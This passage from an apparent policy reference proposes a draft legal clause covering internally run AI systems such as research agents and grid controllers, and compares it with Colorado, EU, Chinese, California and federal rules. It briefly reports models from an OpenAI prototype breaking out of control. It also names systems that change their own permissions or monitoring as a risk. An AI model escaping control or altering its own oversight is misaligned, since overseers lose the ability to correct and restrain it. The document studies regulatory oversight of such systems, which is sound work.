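If a law depends on where staff use a model, a large developer can also move the work by putting its research agents on computers in another country and letting its engineers direct them from there. A chemical plant can't move its work this way, which is partly why the Seveso directive can apply to a site. Kwon and Casper point out a related limit in New York's law, which covers frontier models only if a company develops, deploys or operates them at least partly in the state.

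A test based on the company as a whole makes moving computers abroad less useful, because the law can count worldwide spending and apply to any company that does business in the jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper mention a penalty that would suit this approach, restricting a company's public releases until its internal systems comply. A developer that earns billions from American or European customers would then have to leave that market, as well as move its computers, to escape the law. Lawmakers would need to state that the duties cover systems abroad, and checking a foreign data centre would still require the company's cooperation or another government's help.

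The threat is much weaker against a company that sells nothing, since it has no customers to lose. Such a company still needs investors, specialised chips, electricity and researchers who are willing to relocate, and these tie it to particular countries for a while. How readily AI companies would move is uncertain. Filing a quarterly report costs far less than moving a large research operation, but a rule that could stop a company's most valuable research for months would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

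## A combined rule, compared with the existing laws

A first-use test covers all four test systems, but it also covers a florist's delivery program. Each narrower test misses at least one system that a law ought to cover, so a rule could combine several tests. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The draft clause below is one way to do this. It is this reference's own proposal, not taken from any existing law or bill.

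> 1\. This Act covers an AI system if any of the following applies:
>
> (a) its output materially influences a decision about a person's rights, safety, or access to work or services;
>
> (b) it runs on a capable model, whether its developer or anyone else operates it, and it either has high-level access rights or does at least a quarter of an organisation's AI research, measured by tasks or computing power; or
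>
> (c) it sends commands to critical infrastructure without a person approving each one.
>
> 2\. A capable model is one that shows dangerous abilities in the regulator's test, or that took more than 10^25 operations to train.
>
> 3\. A system has high-level access rights if, without a person approving each action, it can change software or data that others rely on, alter a model's weights, or change its own permissions or monitoring.
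>
> 4\. Paragraph 1(b) does not apply to a system that an organisation uses only for research, until the system gains high-level access rights or its work contributes to a commercial model.

### Why the clause uses these words

Paragraph 1(a) keeps the rights-impact test and borrows "materially influences" from Colorado. It covers a system even if a person reviews the decision. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado's law has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, and under OMB's M-25-21, a use of AI can likewise be high-impact with or without human oversight. This seems right, because a recruiter who has seen a ranking may find it hard to ignore. The paragraph includes the word "work" because a job isn't a service.

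Paragraphs 1(c) and 3 do depend on human approval, because a command to a power station can do damage before anyone has read it, whereas an unfair ranking harms someone through the person who relies on it. The approval must involve real review, for which the Colorado General Assembly has already written a usable standard. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the output. An engineer who approves 600 actions in a shift would probably fail this standard.

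The clause covers systems. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended regulating developers instead, because the abilities of today's frontier systems come from a combination of the underlying model, computing power and "scaffolding" (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). This is a good argument against examining one model at a time. The draft partly addresses it by considering what the whole system can reach and what work it does, but a developer could still combine two models that each fall short of "capable".

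The clause also needs a definition of AI. Slaughter and May report that many providers struggle to distinguish AI from conventional statistical optimisation, an important distinction for grid software. OMB's definition would help because it excludes software whose behaviour people have defined entirely through rules, but excludes no other system for being too simple. The clause would therefore exclude a protective relay with a fixed setting and cover a trained grid controller.

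The phrase "anyone, including its developer" covers internal deployment, as well as a trading firm that downloads a published model and runs it as a team of research agents. CSIS points out that California and New York put duties only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put them on computing providers and auditors. "Runs" is better than "uses" because a company could claim that it had only tested a model and never used it.

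A model can count as capable under either the regulator's test or the compute limit, because each alone would miss some models. The test can identify a small but dangerous model, and the limit covers a large one whose developer has avoided testing it. The limit will become outdated, but the test can still cover efficient models that fall below it.

The clause sets the threshold for "substantial" at a quarter to avoid the trouble that California has with "extensively", though a quarter is still an arbitrary figure. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, which is just above the threshold.

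Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on whether a system does consequential work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The clause uses versions of the first two as grounds for coverage. It leaves out the third because reduced safeguards are normal in a sealed safety test, but they are a good reason to impose heavier duties on a system already covered.

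The research exemption applies only to paragraph 1(b), so an experiment that affects real job applicants or a live power grid is not exempt. The exemption ends when a system gains high-level access rights, because otherwise a company that never sold its models could keep it indefinitely. The exemption is still a weak point. If OpenAI's prototype had run only in research tests, the exemption might have lasted until the models broke out in July. The clause would have supported a duty to report the attack, but the regulator might have had no notice beforehand.

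### The four test systems under each law

The table assumes that private companies run all four systems and that the lab assistant's developer has no larger model. It includes laws already passed, even if their duties begin later.

| Rule | Lab assistant | Research agents | Grid controller | Hiring screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Not covered: private company | Not covered: private company | Not covered: private operator | Not covered: private employer |
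| Colorado's law | Not covered: no decisions about people | Not covered: no decisions about people | Not covered: no decisions about individuals | Covered: ranks applicants |
| EU AI Act | Disputed: model rules may not reach in-house use | Disputed: same doubt, and they run in California | Covered, probably: failure could endanger people | Covered: listed employment use |
| China's Interim Measures | Not covered: no public service | Not covered: no public service | Not covered: no public content service | Not covered: no public service |
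| SB 53 | Not covered: too little training compute | Not covered: too little training compute | Not covered: specialised software | Not covered: not a frontier model |
| Draft clause | Not covered: no high-level access or research role | Covered: both access and research role | Covered: unapproved commands | Covered: influences access to work |

Of the twenty results for existing laws, three are "covered" and two are "disputed". This count overstates the gap, because M-25-21 would cover the grid controller and the hiring screener at a federal agency, and laws outside the table often cover the grid controller.

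The gap is clearest for the research agents, which none of the five existing rules definitely covers. M-25-21 binds the wrong organisations, Colorado's law applies only to decisions about a person, China's applies only to public services, and California's compute threshold is too high. Whether the EU's Act covers the agents depends on how courts read it. Because the reasons differ, no single change of wording would solve all these problems.

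The clause deliberately leaves out the lab assistant, which leaves a risk that someone could steal the assistant's weights and give the model all the access its developer withheld. A separate duty to secure the weights of any capable model would address this risk better than treating every office assistant as a dangerous system.

### Three systems that should have light duties or none

Suppose a university trains a language model with 10^21 operations to study how neural networks learn grammar. According to the website SAIG, the European Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, audio, images or video. The university's model used a hundredth of that amount and a ten-thousandth of the draft's limit. The clause doesn't cover it unless it meets the test for dangerous abilities, which is unlikely.

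The clause does give the wrong result if two doctoral students rent a leading model and have it run most of their experiments on the small model. The rented model is capable, and it does far more than a quarter of their research. The research exemption doesn't help, because the rented model changes the small model's weights. The students would then be in the same position as a frontier laboratory. Even if they kept the exemption at first, they could lose it when a company used their published method in a product, which they couldn't prevent.

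The clause should therefore cover only research aimed at capable models, and only the power to alter such a model's weights. The commercial limit should depend on the plans of the organisation and its partners, because outsiders may use anything the organisation publishes.

Next, suppose a start-up with 12 employees sells booking software to 40 hairdressers, who have about 20,000 customers between them. It rents a capable model as a coding agent to fix bugs in the live software overnight. The hairdressers rely on that software, so the draft covers this agent and those of thousands of similar firms. A bad update could lose a day of appointments, but that is for the start-up and its customers to sort out.

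A higher access limit would fix this by requiring the software or data to support an essential service or at least 100,000 people outside the organisation. That number is also arbitrary, but unlike the start-up's employee count of 12, it measures how many people a mistake could affect. The clause would still cover the agent if it can change its own permissions. This is acceptable because the start-up can remove that power by changing a setting, and probably should.

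The hospital's tool predicts when patients will leave and assigns each newly admitted patient to a free bed. Hospitals often count as critical infrastructure, and no one approves each assignment, so paragraph 1(c) might cover the tool even though it doesn't control any equipment. Paragraph 1(a) might also cover it, because a bed is part of a health service.

Colorado avoids this result in two ways. Its law excludes routine scheduling that doesn't materially influence access to a service. It also exempts most health-care providers from its main duties, except for employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The scheduling exclusion is the better model because it is narrower. It wouldn't apply to a tool that ranks three patients for the last intensive-care bed, but a hospital-wide exemption would.

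With these changes, shown in bold, the clause reads:

> 1\. This Act covers an AI system if:
>
> (a) its output materially influences a decision about a person's rights, safety, or access to work or services, **except routine scheduling that does not affect who receives a service or how soon**;
>
> (b) anyone, including its developer, runs it on a capable model, and it has high-level access rights or does at least a quarter (by tasks or computing power) of an organisation's AI research **aimed at capable models**; or
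>
> (c) it sends commands, without a person approving each one, to **equipment or networks that deliver an essential service**, **and a wrong command could endanger life or interrupt the service**.
>
> 2\. A capable model is one that passes the regulator's test of dangerous abilities or took more than 10^25 operations to train.
>
> 3\. A system has high-level access rights if, without a person approving each action, it can change software or data that **an essential service or at least 100,000 people outside the organisation** rely on, alter **a capable** model's weights, or change its own permissions or monitoring.
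>
> 4\. Paragraph 1(b) does not apply to a system that an organisation uses only for research, until the system gains high-level access rights or its work contributes to a **capable model that the organisation or a partner plans to supply commercially**.

The new wording doesn't change the results for the four test systems, but it gives companies more to argue about. A laboratory could claim that its small experiments aren't "aimed at" capable models, though that would be hard to believe from a company preparing a very large training run.

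### Duties that increase with the risk

The lightest duty for a covered system would be notification, which could be as simple as filling in a form. Before running a system under paragraph 1(b) or 1(c), an organisation would tell the regulator who runs the system, which model it uses, what it can do without approval and who can stop it. An employer using a hiring screener would instead notify the applicants, as in Colorado.

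Governments already require similar notices. Large frontier developers must register with New York and, as Kwon and Casper note, renew their registration every two years. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires federal agencies to report each high-impact use of AI individually. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would also make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

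Someone has to read the notices. If 10,000 organisations each filed one, an official spending ten minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Governments can afford that, but legislatures don't always fund even this much. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year of the state's new AI law, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

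The next duty would be to write an internal risk assessment. It would apply to organisations whose systems could seriously harm outsiders, including the grid controller's operator and the research agents' developer. M-25-21 is a good example to follow. It requires a federal agency's assessment to include comments from a reviewer who took no part in developing the system, the signature of a named person accepting the risk, and a plan for when the agency will reassess the system. A small company that rents its model could rely on the vendor's tests of the model and assess only the access it has added.

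Very few organisations would need outside audits, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and run capable models with high-level access rights. The research agents' developer would need an audit if it spent that much, and could need audits more often if it ran the agents with reduced safeguards. A grid operator could use its existing reliability audits instead of paying for a new one.

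An auditor needs to check a company against a stricter standard than the company's own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal standards for each developer's framework, along with independent assurance and transparency. This would make audits more useful, though officials would need some time to write standards strict enough to matter.

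Penalties can also depend on whether an organisation broke the law knowingly. Colorado's attorney general normally gives an organisation sixty days to correct a fixable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A start-up that forgot to file a notice deserves the same chance. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. That would suit a company that told the regulator its research agents were office assistants.

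Graded duties don't remove the whole burden of a wide scope. A company still has to work out whether the clause covers it, and a cautious one will pay a lawyer even if the clause doesn't apply. Lawmakers could also increase the duties later without reconsidering who should have them. The regulator could reduce the first problem by publishing worked examples, and the law could address the second by requiring a review of the scope whenever the duties increase.

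### Amending the existing laws

A new general clause may be unnecessary where a short amendment would be enough. Companies, regulators and courts are already learning the existing definitions, and another set would take time to learn and create conflicts. Kwon and Casper make a related argument, that developers should have to meet the same safety and security requirements for internal systems that they already meet for comparable external ones.

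California's SB 53 is the best candidate for amendment. Lowering its compute threshold and widening its definition of a reportable incident would take fewer words than the draft clause, and New York and Illinois could copy the changes. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

EU lawmakers could add "own use" to the rules on models, as they already have to the rules on systems. China could limit the exclusion in its Interim Measures to models below a compute threshold, although regulations about public content would still be an awkward place for rules on research agents. Colorado's law needs no amendment, because it does what its drafters intended.

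Reopening a law can also weaken it. While SB 53 was still a bill, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. An attempt to lower the compute threshold could restart bargaining over the rest of the law.

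Congress could make the existing definitions much harder to fix. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, acknowledges early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Under its plan for "reverse federalism", as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state law. If Congress kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the research agents would remain outside the law nationwide, and California could no longer change that. The blueprint would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. Its measurements might show that the threshold was wrong, but only Congress could change it.

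### Issuing guidance

Guidance is quicker to issue than legislation, and officials can revise it when the technology changes. It would help most with the two disputed results in the table. The European Commission could state that a company places a systemic-risk model on the market when its own staff start using it, and give an example involving AI-run research. A court might disagree, but companies would know what the Commission expected.

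American officials could do something similar, as Colorado's attorney general is already doing for "materially influence". IFP, an American think tank, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines for managing the risks of rapid AI improvement, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. States may not need a new law to share confidential reports either. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) says an existing platform for financial regulation could give them a secure channel.

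The EU's experience so far is less encouraging, as Slaughter and May found that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems offer little beyond the Act and its recitals. Guidance also can't contradict the law it explains. California's officials can't treat 6 × 10^25 operations as exceeding the 10^26 threshold, and federal officials can't interpret M-25-21 as binding private companies.

The best choice therefore depends on the jurisdiction. The EU should probably start with guidance, because the Act can be read to cover internal models. California needs an amendment, because its problem is mainly a number in the statute. The combined clause is most useful to a legislature writing its first general AI law, as Congress and China's lawmakers may soon be, because it can settle how the law treats internal systems before companies and courts spend years arguing about the word "deploy".
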